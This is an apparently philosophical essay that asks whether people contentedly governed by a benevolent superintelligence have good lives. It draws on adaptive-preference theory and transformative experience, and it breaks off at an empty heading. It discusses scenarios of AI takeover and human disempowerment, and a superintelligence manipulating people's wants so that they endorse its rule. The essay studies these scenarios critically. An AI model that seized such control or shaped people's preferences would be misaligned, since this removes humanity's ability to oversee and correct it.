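# What a humanity cared for by superintelligence would want: adaptive preferences and transformative experience

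## What is being asked about a humanity cared for by superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms people, both individually and in organised groups, at practically every intellectual task. Much of the debate about such systems concerns the harm they might do, but a different question arises if they do none. Suppose a superintelligence looks after humanity competently and kindly for several generations. It ends poverty and most disease. It also makes the large decisions, such as which technologies to develop, how to divide resources between regions and generations, and whether to settle other planets. People fall in love, raise children and learn musical instruments. When someone asks whether they would like humanity to run its own affairs again, they sincerely say no.

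Suppose a superintelligence cares for future humans, and they want to keep living that way. Most people alive today would want the opposite for them. Each group could think the other mistaken, the people of today because their descendants have forgotten what they lost, and the descendants because their ancestors dreaded a life they had never tried.

Self-authorship means that people collectively make the decisions that shape humanity's future. A cared-for humanity is a population for which a benevolent superintelligence meets every need and makes those decisions instead. The later verdict is what cared-for people would say about their way of life once they have lived it. A favourable later verdict shows what those people like, but it may not show what they would endorse under idealized reflection, an imagined process of thinking with better information and fewer errors. Philosophers use idealized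 reflection as a standard for what someone really values, though it has problems of its own.

Some survey evidence supports the claim about people today, though the questions concerned smaller matters than the fate of the species. For the ninth round of its Global Dialogues survey, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like community decisions handled. Only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them and 8.4% chose another person doing so, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them. Doubts about competence do not fully explain this. Even when asked to assume that the AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never set the rules everyone lives under. The sample came from an online panel and two thirds of it was under 35, so the figures only suggest a leaning. Rutgers' *Americans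 Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten of 5,154 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2026 would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Neither survey covered a system that had already governed well for generations, and CIP suspects that attitudes to delegation will shift.

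### What cared-for people have lost, and whether they could get it back

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good day-to-day lives; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Cared-for people have their day-to-day lives intact, but they have clearly lost their influence over civilisation's course. Whether the superintelligence dominates them depends on what would make its power legitimate. Self-authorship requires slightly more than the absence of disenfranchisement, because humanity under a single human dictator would still be enfranchised in Bales's sense, even though people collectively decided nothing. Bales assumes AI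 systems with no concern for human flourishing, and he mostly leaves aside whether disempowerment is bad. In the case of a cared-for humanity, the AI does have that concern, and the whole question is whether disempowerment is bad.

A good deal depends on what these people could do if they changed their minds. The case therefore comes in three versions:

- *No return.* Humanity cannot recover control, whatever it comes to want.
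- *On request.* The superintelligence would hand control back if people asked for it. They do not ask.
- *Lost skills.* The offer stands, but after generations without practice people no longer know how to govern themselves.

Some writers expect something close to the no-return version. The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a mature superintelligence would have no use for people, and so no motive to exploit them as people exploit farm animals. Keeping humanity in comfort would take a trivial share of the available matter, so even slight regard for human welfare would be enough to give people good lives, though not more than a sliver of the universe. One commenter objected that this balance is fragile, because slightly less regard would lead to extinction and slightly more to real power-sharing. The post also argues that a superintelligence could govern without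 coercing anyone, since people's decisions remain their own even though they obey physics in every detail. But a governing superintelligence would choose among possible futures for humanity, which physical laws do not do.

### An old worry about kind guardians

Philosophers worried about comfortable guardianship long before anyone thought of a machine as the guardian. In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant described people who live under "tutelage", unable to use their own understanding without direction from someone else. He wrote that a person in this condition "has come to be fond of his state" and really is incapable, for the present, of using his reason, because nobody has ever let him try. The lost-skills version combines fondness and incapacity in the same way. Kant thought the incapacity could be cured. He compared it to learning to walk, which people manage after a few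 falls, and thought their guardians exaggerated the danger.

Kant was much stricter about permanence. He held that a contract by which a church assembly bound later generations to an unchangeable creed would be void, because one age may not put the next in a position where it cannot correct errors. He was writing about religion, but his argument also applies to the no-return version, and it does not depend on whether later generations are happy.

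Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, imagined a power standing over the citizens of a democracy that would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would resemble a parent's authority, except that it would keep people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood, and would be glad to see them enjoy themselves. Tocqueville expected citizens to put up with such arrangements and often to count them as benefits. He also doubted that an occasional vote would save them, since people who have given up the habit of governing themselves are poorly equipped to choose who governs. If he was right, the version in which people get control on request would not last, because knowing when to ask for control, and what to ask for, is a skill that fades without use.

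The closest precedent for the modern case is John Stuart Mill's "good despot", in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Mill granted his opponents an all-seeing ruler, good laws and fair taxes, then asked what sort of people would grow up under such a government. He thought that few people take the trouble to think when their thinking can have no effect, and that people with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. Under a good despotism their minds are "formed by, and consenting to, this abdication of their own energies". Because the regime produces this consent, the consent is weak evidence in the regime's favour.

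Mill considered a despot who lets the people govern while holding power in reserve. He objected that the people would still have their liberty only by the despot's permission, as slaves of an indulgent master. The same objection applies to the on-request version if the superintelligence could take back the control it had returned. Mill also predicted that any education worth the name eventually leads people to claim control of their own actions. Well-educated descendants who felt no such wish would be evidence against this prediction. Mill could reply that their education had not been real, but then no evidence could ever refute him. His historical support was also thin, resting largely on the decline of Rome and sweeping remarks about "Oriental" peoples.

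### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known modern version of this worry, one that doesn't require a despot. They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. For example, a state that relies on its citizens' work and taxes has to keep them educated and broadly willing to cooperate. AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes this dependence and also weakens deliberate steering, so outcomes drift away from what people want. Drift in one system spreads to others, as when companies that have replaced their workers spend the proceeds on influencing policy. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and the loss is effectively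 irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to obtain food and energy, from relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks. A cared-for humanity is the most comfortable form of relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues accept that relative disempowerment need not lower quality of life below today's level, at least in economic terms, but they still call it an enormous loss of human potential.

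That judgement needs some standard besides satisfaction, and their own definitions do not supply one. They define a system's alignment as the degree to which it satisfies what humans want, so a society whose members no longer want self-authorship counts as very well aligned. They see part of the difficulty, noting that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a central source of meaning would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures.

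Modern writers also discuss the lost-skills version. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of "enfeeblement", in which people forget how to maintain their own civilisation and become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) argues that the loss would go deeper than know-how, because caring about things is itself a set of skills that need practice: being struck by what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and coordinating with others around it. People who had lost these skills might report no dissatisfaction because nothing mattered to them very much, and an interviewer could easily mistake that for contentment. Rousse's argument is philosophical and offers no measurements, so how far these skills would fade is an open question. Not every lost skill matters, either.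 *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver has lost no power to act on their own values. The dispute is over whether governing is like navigating, which people can give up while keeping their ends, or whether people partly work out their ends by governing.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that most people would lose much if AI replaced humans in positions of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), he writes that the median person today has no effect on the economy or technology and casts a vote that almost never matters, yet is reasonably happy. If near-total disempowerment is already normal, he argues, replacing human bankers and bureaucrats with AI ones would take little from most people. It might help them, since human governments often serve the median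 person badly. He adds that the descendants of aristocrats lost their families' power but live better than their ancestors, who died of smallpox.

Millidge concedes that the change is very bad from the standpoint of a unified humanity; his claim is about individuals. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests the reply that median workers matter collectively because the system needs millions of them. That reply is weaker here, because a benevolent superintelligence will look after people whether or not it needs them. A more awkward problem for Millidge concerns his main evidence, that people without influence are happy. They may be happy because influence would add little to their lives or because they learned long ago not to want it, so their contentment needs explaining as much as the contentment he predicts.

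### Four explanations of contentment

Suppose, then, that the later verdict is favourable. At least four things could have produced it.

1. Adaptation. People came to like the arrangement because nothing else was open to them. Philosophers call such a liking an adaptive preference, and their standard examples come from deprived and oppressed groups.
2. Knowledge. Living the life taught people something about it that no outsider could know. L. A. Paul's term "transformative experience" covers experiences that teach in this way and also change what a person cares about.
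3. Mere habit. People grew up with the arrangement and so did everyone they know. Habit can hold even where alternatives are plentiful, as with someone who eats the same breakfast every day in a town full of cafés.
4. Deliberate shaping. The superintelligence cultivated the contentment, through schooling or conversation or its choice of what people get to see. It may have meant well.

Shaping is especially hard to detect from the outside. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that a test that checks only whether people get what they say they want cannot distinguish a system that respects human agency from one that wins compliance by changing what people want. Every parent shapes a child's wants, but a superintelligence that shaped people's wants would also be shaping how they judge its rule.

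People's approval of present-day chatbots can already be explained in more than one way. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, take over the user's moral judgements, or script personal decisions word for word. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for these effects got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This may be due to a weakness in short-term ratings or to a robust human wish to defer, and we cannot tell which from the ratings alone. Some users sent messages that the AI had drafted and regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". They could compare the message with the way they normally wrote, whereas people born into a cared-for humanity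 would have no earlier self to compare with.

The choice among the four explanations matters because contentment is evidence that a life is good only so far as people would be less content if the life were bad. In the language of probability, one multiplies the prior odds that the life is good by the ratio

P(content | good) / P(content | bad).

In this invented example, an arrangement is equally likely to be good or bad. If 95% of people would be content with a good arrangement and 90% with a bad one, learning that a person is content raises the probability that it is good from 50% to about 51%. If only 20% would be content with a bad one, the probability rises to about 83%.

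If the superintelligence thoroughly shapes people, the ratio is one, because it could make them content in either case. Adaptation brings the ratio close to one if people adjust to almost anything. Contentment that comes from habit is a little better as evidence, because people sometimes break habits that hurt, so a long-lived habit is at least a sign that the arrangement is bearable. Contentment is strong evidence of what the life is like only when it comes from knowledge of that life. Even then, people who have never governed themselves know only one of the two lives they are comparing.

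A ratio of one is not evidence for or against the descendants' life being good, and people can be right about their lives for poor reasons. The same test applies to their ancestors, the people of today. They grew up in cultures that prize self-government and have never lived under a benevolent superintelligence, so habit and upbringing may explain a good part of their attachment to self-authorship.

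The most likely explanation for people's contentment depends on the version of the case. If they cannot take back control, adaptation is the obvious explanation, because they are content with the only thing they can have. If they really can have control on request, adaptation becomes a much weaker explanation, while habit and shaping remain as plausible as before. The version in which people have lost the necessary skills is harder to classify. They are offered control but could not take it up, so whether their contentment counts as adaptive depends on what it takes for an option to be closed.

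## When does adapting to circumstances discredit a preference?

Everyone adjusts their wants to what they can get. A child who wants to be the world's best basketball player usually grows into an adult who wants something more attainable, and nobody thinks the adult is deluded. But if an employer has underpaid a woman all her life and she has no complaints, few people would treat her silence as proof that her wages are fair. Philosophers have spent more than four decades trying to explain the difference, and their answers have different implications for a humanity cared for by superintelligence.

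### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preference" and illustrated it with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1982), Elster used the fable to criticize utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he does not want them. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he could not have them, so his lack of interest can hardly justify keeping them from him.

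According to Elster, wanting what one cannot have causes discomfort, which sets off a process that weakens the want. The person neither chooses this process nor notices it; it takes place "behind my back", as Elster puts it. He contrasts it with character planning, in which a person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and deliberately tries to change what she wants, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. Both people may end up content with the same situation, but Elster thinks only the planner's contentment is compatible with her autonomy.

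The two processes can affect preferences differently. A planner tends to value what she can have more highly, while someone who adapts tends to disparage what he cannot have, and often overshoots, becoming meeker than his situation requires. The later verdict may therefore offer a clue to which process produced it. Descendants sound like planners if they praise their own lives, and more like the fox if they insist that self-government was always miserable.

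Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning, and here he does rely on reversibility. Suppose a farm worker who prefers the countryside moves to the city and comes to prefer it there. Sending him back to the farm will restore his old preference if he has merely got used to the city, but not by itself if he has learned what city life is like. Elster calls this the salient difference, though he does not treat it as a definition. He notes that addictions are irreversible too, and that preferences acquired by learning can sometimes be reversed. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, adds that entrenched habit looks much like learning from the outside. A farmer who worked in the city and then came home might be well informed about both lives or simply attached to one by habit.

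A reversal of preference is hard to interpret. Suppose people cared for by a superintelligence took back control and came to like having it. Their earlier contentment would look adaptive, but so would their new enthusiasm, since they would apparently like whatever they had. Elster noted that if preferences simply follow situations in both directions, we can't use them to choose between situations. A preference that survives release isn't always trustworthy either. In 1973 a robber held several bank employees hostage in a Stockholm vault, and some of them became attached to their captors. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) recounts that one hostage begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and that her family later became friends with one robber's family. The attachment lasted after she was freed, but hardly anyone would take it as evidence that captivity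 is good.

Elster's essay also offers a test that can be applied without waiting for a reversal. If a person wants something, is free both to have it and not to have it, and knows this, then necessity did not produce the want. The want may have other disreputable causes, but it is not adaptive. Elster adds a weaker sign for cases where people have no choice. Someone who wants many things they cannot get evidently does not adjust every want to what is available. So if a cared-for population complained about many other things it could not have, but never about its lack of control, its acceptance of that lack would be more believable than if it found everything perfect.

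It also matters whether the preference came before the restriction. People sometimes close off options because of what they already want, as when a couple marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. If the first generation freely voted for permanent care, its preference would have caused the restriction and so could not be an adaptation to it. Their grandchildren's preference could be, because the restriction was in place before they had any preferences. Elster warns that even people who chose a restriction may later go on liking it only because they can no longer undo it.

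Elster argues that a large enough gain in autonomy can outweigh a loss of satisfaction, and he illustrates this with a stylised history of the Industrial Revolution. Call pre-industrial Britain *x*, industrial Britain *y*, and an industrial society with more widely shared benefits *z*. Before industrialisation, people rank *x* highest. Afterwards, they rank *z* above *y* and *y* above *x*. Suppose they are less satisfied in *y* than they were in *x*, because their wants have grown faster than their means. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must say that Britain should have stayed in *x*. Elster rejects this conclusion because he thinks people gained autonomy when they stopped limiting their wants to what they could get.

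Under a benevolent superintelligence the reverse could happen, with satisfaction rising partly because people want less. Elster's argument implies that this rise would not settle whether the change was good. But the argument depends on recognising autonomous wants, which he admits he cannot define. Mongin observes that two of Elster's tentative criteria disagree about the Industrial Revolution. One criterion treats the workers' desire for *z*, which they cannot have, as a sign of autonomy. The other is that a change in what is possible may turn a preference into indifference but should never reverse it. The workers did reverse their ranking of *x* and *y*, which suggests that their preferences are not autonomous. This no-reversal condition is also meant for one person at two times, so it does not apply to descendants born into care, who never held their ancestors' ranking.

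### People who do not complain

Elster worried about how a preference arose, while writers who came to the subject through poverty worried more about what deprived people end up accepting. The economist Amartya Sen drew on reports of health in India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. As Begon (2015) recounts in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although the widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness. The widows had learned to expect less because of their position in the family.

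Sen's example is convincing because a medical examination could show how healthy the widows were without relying on how they felt about their health. No similar test exists for self-authorship. An observer can establish that cared-for people do not make the large decisions, but those people already know that, and the disagreement is over whether it matters.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln. The kiln gave women heavier work than men, paid them less and never promoted them. Jayamma did not protest or waste energy on being upset, because she thought nothing could change. Nussbaum concluded that Jayamma did not see herself as someone with rights that others could violate.

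Nussbaum thinks an adapted preference is a problem only when it is for something a person should not prefer, other things being equal. Its unconscious origin does not make it a problem, since people also give up childhood ambitions without noticing and are usually better off for it. To decide what people should prefer, she uses a list of central capabilities, meaning opportunities that everyone needs for a flourishing life. The list includes health, bodily integrity, and the ability to participate effectively in the political choices that govern one's life.

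That last item seems to count decisively against a cared-for humanity, but Nussbaum's account faces two objections. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, complains that Nussbaum never says clearly what an adaptive preference is, and Begon points to an apparent circularity in her method. The list is supposed to rest on agreement among people whose preferences are reliable, but preferences count as reliable only if they favour what is on the list. If a billion contented descendants said that political participation was unnecessary for a good life, Nussbaum would have to drop the item or find some further reason to disregard them.

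Serene Khader, who works on women's empowerment in poor countries, counts an adaptive preference as inappropriate when it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that did not favour such flourishing, and the person would probably revise it after examining it and living in better conditions. The third criterion makes the definition partly testable. But the definition covers only basic flourishing, and if Millidge is right that most people today live reasonably happily without influence, influence over civilisation's course may not be part of that.

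On Anita Superson's account, a desire is deformed only if someone else benefits from it. Patriarchy benefits when women want to serve, which helps explain why it produces that desire. This requirement distinguishes Jayamma, whose silence saves money for the kiln, from someone who has accepted a bad knee. It also makes the superintelligence's motives and interests relevant.

### In defence of adapting

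Some philosophers think this suspicion of adaptive preferences is excessive. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences others had dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational. On his test, a preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, however she acquired it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, gives an example that supports this view. Amy's parents forced her into tennis as a child, hoping to get rich from her talent. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. Forbidding her to play would harm her, even though her preference began with coercion.

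People examine a preference using standards they acquired somewhere. Amy can draw on school, friends and other adults, and can compare her parents with her friends' parents. People raised entirely under a superintelligence's care would have no such outside sources, so their endorsement would be weak evidence, for the same reason that consent is weak evidence under Mill's good despot.

Breakey also thinks that critics have misread the fable. The fox's mistake is to believe, falsely and without evidence, that the grapes are sour. It would have been sensible for him to stop wanting them while admitting that they were probably delicious, because a desire that one cannot satisfy brings disappointment and anxiety with no benefit. Breakey calls this "Hellenistic adaptation", after the Stoics and Epicureans. It can be deliberate or largely unconscious, but it is usually somewhere in between, as when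 people tell themselves to get over a former lover. If so, many ordinary cases do not fit clearly on either side of Elster's distinction between planning and adapting.

An interviewer can apply his distinction by checking what a descendant believes about self-government. A descendant who knows its history, including its successes, and still does not want it has not made the fox's mistake, unlike one who believes that every self-governing society ended in famine. However, the superintelligence may have written the history books, which would make false beliefs harder to detect.

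Baber makes the more radical objection that the classic cases are not cases of adapted preference at all. She takes a preference to be a disposition to choose, so whether Jayamma prefers her job depends on what she would do if offered a better one. Baber is confident that Jayamma would gladly take it, and thinks she has only stopped longing for one. Baber's other example is Vasanti, who stayed for years with a violent husband because she thought she would otherwise have to beg in the street. She left when she discovered that her family would take her back. She had always preferred a home without beatings, but had wrongly believed she couldn't have one.

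This is persuasive about Vasanti, whose behaviour supports it. The claim about Jayamma is a conjecture, since nobody made her the offer. The dispute is also partly verbal. On both Elster's and Baber's accounts, the fox would leap for the grapes if a branch sagged within reach. Elster would say that the fox's old desire had returned, and Baber that his preference had never gone away. But Baber's version has a practical advantage, because it directs attention to what people would do rather than how they feel.

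Surveys also need careful interpretation. In many countries, a large share of women have told interviewers that a husband may be justified in beating his wife. Baber suspects that many of them were describing the local rules, having never heard of any others. In Nigeria, the share who said it was all right fell from 44% to 21% between 2003 and 2013, and she takes such rapid changes as a sign that women had received new information. People cared for by a superintelligence who tell an interviewer that it ought to make the large decisions might likewise only be describing how things are done.

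Dale Dorsey goes further, arguing that if the standard examples are troubling, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. Nearly everyone has adapted to being unable to fly, and nothing is wrong with that. The problem in Jayamma's case is her pay, and perhaps her ignorance of her rights, and both would be wrong even if she had never adapted to them. If Dorsey is right, showing that cared-for people adapted does not discredit their preferences. A critic must find some other fault, such as a false belief, manipulation or a real loss.

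### The three versions

The accounts agree fairly well about a humanity that could have control back on request, and much less about the others.

| Account | No return | On request | Lost skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Probably adaptive | Not adaptive, if people know the offer is real | Adaptive if people sense that they could not take up the offer |
| Nussbaum | Suspect, because people lack a central capability | Acceptable, so long as people value having the offer | Suspect, because the capability exists only on paper |
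| Khader | Suspect only if self-authorship is part of basic flourishing | The same, but refusing a real offer suggests that people would not revise the preference | The same, and harder to test |
| Superson | Suspect only if somebody gains from people's contentment | The same | The same |
| Bruckner | Rational if people would endorse it on reflection | The same | Doubtful if people have also lost the skills of reflection |
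| Baber | Unclear, because acceptance does not reveal what people would choose | A real preference for care, if people are well informed | A preference for care over governing badly |
| Dorsey | Adaptation is not a fault | The same | The same |

Nussbaum's list concerns opportunities, which people may leave unused. Begon gives the example of a celibate monk, who can see the value of the sexual opportunities he forgoes. In the on-request version, descendants who treasure the right to resume control but never exercise it are like the monk. Descendants who would not mind if the offer expired have the same options, but they are rejecting the capability itself, so their preference would conflict with the list.

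Baber's approach is most useful for the lost-skills version. Vasanti had to choose between bundles, each containing something good and something bad. People who have forgotten how to govern face bundles too, and might rank them as follows:

1. governing themselves competently
2. living under the superintelligence's care
3. governing themselves badly

Only the last two are available, so they choose care. An observer who concluded that they prefer care to self-authorship would make the mistake that Baber attributes to Vasanti's observers. The remedy would be to give people more options. If the superintelligence offered a long apprenticeship in government, with real decisions and a safety net, we would learn much more about people's preferences from their response than from their refusal to take over tomorrow.

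There is also some reason to expect people to be most content where they have the least chance of control. Elster discusses a finding from *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of US troops, that men in branches with good prospects of promotion were more frustrated about promotion than men in branches with poor ones. Frequent promotions may have raised unrealistic hopes. Elster suggests that they may instead have freed the men from adapting their wants to poor prospects, because there was now some point in wanting promotion. Either way, a real prospect of self-government could make cared-for people less satisfied without making their lives worse. If they remained content despite that prospect, their contentment would mean more than that of people who had no such prospect.

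### Is a cared-for humanity oppressed?

The standard examples of adaptive preferences come from oppressed groups, and much of what makes their contentment suspect would be missing for people cared for by a superintelligence. These people would not be hungry or overworked, and no better-paid group would be doing lighter work beside them. A benevolent superintelligence would have no reason to punish complaints, so fear would not explain why people don't complain.

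It is also hard to say who gains from people's contentment. The superintelligence does not need human labour, and on Superson's account this alone might mean that people's contentment is not suspect. But if the superintelligence, or whoever built it, has other plans for most of the universe, humanity's contentment with a small part of it would benefit them, much as Jayamma's modest wants benefited the kiln.

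Elster thought that subjects become content because frustration is painful to them, not because their contentment is convenient for their rulers. He also thought that rulers can inspire devotion only when they are not deliberately trying to. That may be true of human rulers, but a superintelligence that understood people well enough might be able to do it deliberately. The resulting contentment would be manipulated rather than adaptive, and Elster condemned manipulation outright as a violation of autonomy.

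If there is no manipulation, only dependence remains of the analogy. Cared-for people live well because another agent wants them to. Republican political philosophers, the best known today being Philip Pettit, hold that this dependence is enough to make a person unfree. Their usual example, like Mill's, is the slave of an indulgent master, and they call the relationship domination however gently the master behaves. By this standard the no-return version is domination, and the on-request version may be too, if only the superintelligence's goodwill ensures that it would honour the request.

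One objection is that the example of the kind master persuades us because of facts about human masters. Their moods change, and when they die their slaves may pass to worse men, so a prudent slave flatters his master and watches his words. A superintelligence whose benevolence was stable would give people no reason to do this. In Pettit's earlier work, power is not arbitrary if something forces it to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects, and good engineering might conceivably do that. His later work requires that the people themselves control the power, which built-in kindness could not provide. The later requirement seems closer to what troubles people about the kind master, since a slave whose master was incapable of cruelty would still have no say. But this is unlikely to persuade someone who does not already value having a say.

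Cared-for people could be dominated and still be right about their own happiness. Begon distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to a person's well-being from preferences that are a poor guide to what justice owes her. A malnourished widow who gives her food to her children may, as Khader has argued, be acting rationally on what she cares about most. But her satisfaction gives the authorities no reason to put her behind better-fed widowers in the queue for health care. Similarly, a descendant could be right that a cared-for life suits her and still be entitled to a share in humanity's decisions that she has no wish to claim. This view avoids the insulting suggestion that billions of people are fooling themselves, but it requires an argument that they are entitled to such a share.

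### A dilemma, and two ways out

A critic of the later verdict therefore has two kinds of account to choose from, and each runs into trouble.

Accounts based on how a preference arose discredit too many preferences. Begon grants that in one sense all preferences are adaptive, since everyone forms them in light of what they can expect. The problem is unusually acute here because people alive today have had no alternative to human government. If a lack of alternatives discredits their descendants' preference for being cared for, it also discredits their own preference for self-authorship.

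Accounts that judge a preference by its content avoid this problem by assuming the answer. A critic who says that cared-for people prefer something they should not must already assume that self-authorship is worth more than those people think. An admirer of care could just as easily list freedom from the burdens of government among the things people should want, and conclude that their ancestors had adapted to drudgery.

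The best way to defend the origin account is to weaken its claim. Adaptation need not make a preference irrational or unworthy of respect. It only means that we can't infer, from people liking what they have, that it is better than what they could not get. People who are content without wings are perfectly sensible, but their contentment is no evidence that wings would be unpleasant. This weaker account does not cast suspicion too widely, because it does not call anyone's preference defective, and Dorsey could accept it. However, it cannot be used to show that the descendants are mistaken.

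For content, the most promising reply is to judge people's options instead of their choices. In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, Terlazzo proposes an account of autonomy that specifies which options a person must have but not which one she should prefer. A critic would then need to show only that people should be able to choose self-authorship. Even an admirer of care might agree, since a preference for care means more when people could have refused it. This standard would count against the no-return version and probably the lost-skills version, but it would leave people in the on-request version free to want whatever they want.

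We still have to decide which options matter, since nobody thinks that descendants are deprived because they cannot choose to live under a pharaoh. Breakey suggests a way to do this without starting from a list. He observes that people facing widespread powerlessness often do not adapt. They fall into learned helplessness, a passive resignation in which they still want things but no longer act to get them. Perhaps, then, people need control over some parts of their lives, and we can identify needs by looking for conditions to which people fail to adapt.

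This test is attractive because it could go either way. If people under excellent care became listless and resigned, that would be evidence that self-authorship is a need. If they flourished, it would look more like a want that people can lose without harm. But Breakey is talking about control over some facets of a person's own life, which cared-for people keep, and a need to run one's own household does not imply a need to help run a civilisation. I could infer little from my neighbour's despair at losing his job about how he would react to losing a vote on settling Mars.

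Even Elster thought that social decisions should follow a new preference when someone tries a thing he expected to dislike and finds that he likes it, because the new preference rests on experience. The contented descendants can claim to be in this position, since they have lived under care and their ancestors have not. Mongin noticed that Elster neglects the problem of inexperience in his own treatment of the Industrial Revolution, where he has pre-industrial villagers rank an industrial society they could hardly have imagined. People today who rank self-authorship above care may be doing something similar.

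## Could living that life teach what no outsider can know?

Parents, soldiers and religious converts often tell people who question their choices that nobody can judge such a life without living it. Contented descendants could give their critics the same answer. The philosopher L. A. Paul has written the most influential account of when this answer is good and what difficulty it creates for people who must decide beforehand.

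### Vampires and parents

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines that someone gets a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Her friends and relatives have all accepted. They tell her that it is fabulous, but say that no human can understand what it is like. Whether she accepts or refuses, she has to choose without knowing what life as a vampire would be like.

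Paul thinks that the decision to have a first child has the same structure. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she sets out the problem using decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. A rational chooser gives each possible outcome a value V and a probability P, then picks the act with the highest expected value:

EV(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(outcome)

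The argument then has five steps.

1. People usually decide whether to have a child by asking what being a parent would be like for them. The values they need are therefore largely subjective values, meaning the values of living through each outcome.
2. To estimate a subjective value, a person has to know what the experience is like, and for some experiences she can only learn this by having them. The standard example is Mary, a scientist invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who grows up in a black-and-white room. She can learn all the science of colour there and still not know what it is like to see red.
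3. Having a first child is an experience of this kind.
4. A childless person therefore has no value to enter for parenthood, and can't calculate an expected value.
5. So she can't make a rational choice on this basis.

Ordinary uncertainty is less serious. A gambler doesn't know which card will come up, but he knows what winning is worth to him. Even when the probabilities are unknown, he can follow a rule such as taking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but he still has to know how the outcomes compare in value. A diner who has eaten steak and fish can use that rule to choose steak over an unusual fish dish, but he can't use it to choose between marmalade and Vegemite if he has never tasted anything like Vegemite.

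The argument applies to refusing as well as accepting. Someone who stays childless because she thinks she would hate being a parent is also guessing at a value she can't know without becoming one. If living under a superintelligence's care is a new kind of experience, people today can't rationally reject it on the grounds that it would feel empty, or accept it on the grounds that it would feel peaceful.

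They can still reject it on other grounds. Paul sets moral considerations aside in the parenthood case, and she explains in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) that they matter but often don't settle such personal choices. Her argument doesn't affect Kant's objection to binding later generations or the republican objection to living at someone else's mercy, because neither depends on how a cared-for life feels.

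### Learning something and being changed by it

A transformative experience combines two changes, one epistemic and one personal, that can occur separately. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is an epistemic transformation, because the taster learns what it is like, but it rarely changes what anyone cares about. Ruth Chang's *Transformative Choices* (2015) gives the example of a pill that scrambles someone's brain. This is a personal transformation, because it changes who she is, but she learns nothing from it.

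In Paul's *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), a person who learns what something is like discovers further things about it, and these discoveries change what she values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* allows a looser connection, in which the new preferences may simply accompany the new knowledge.

How the new preferences arise matters little to someone facing the choice, since she will end up with them either way, but anyone who wants to treat them as evidence needs to know. If vampires are happy because they have discovered that speed and strength are marvellous, their enthusiasm is evidence about vampire life. But if the bite makes its victims adore whatever happens to them next, their enthusiasm is evidence only about the bite. Paul makes the same point with a frontal lobotomy. Even if everyone who had had one seemed very content, nobody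 would take this as a reason to have the operation, because the operation itself produced the contentment.

A changed preference is therefore evidence about a way of life only if the person changed because of what she learned. One test is whether she would have felt differently if she had learned something different. Even parenthood is a mixed case. Paul traces the change in new parents partly to the experience of seeing and holding their child, and partly to hormonal changes in mothers and fathers. Hormones might make parents devoted whether or not parenthood was going well for them.

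We could apply the test to a cared-for humanity if the quality of care varied. Suppose the superintelligence governed some regions superbly and others badly, with long delays and foolish decisions. If people in the badly governed regions were less content, contentment would depend at least partly on what people had found out about their care. If everyone were equally content, the lobotomy would be a better comparison. But even the first result would show only that people notice bad care, not that they would notice a lack of self-authorship, since every region would lack it.

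### Is the experience really so hard to imagine?

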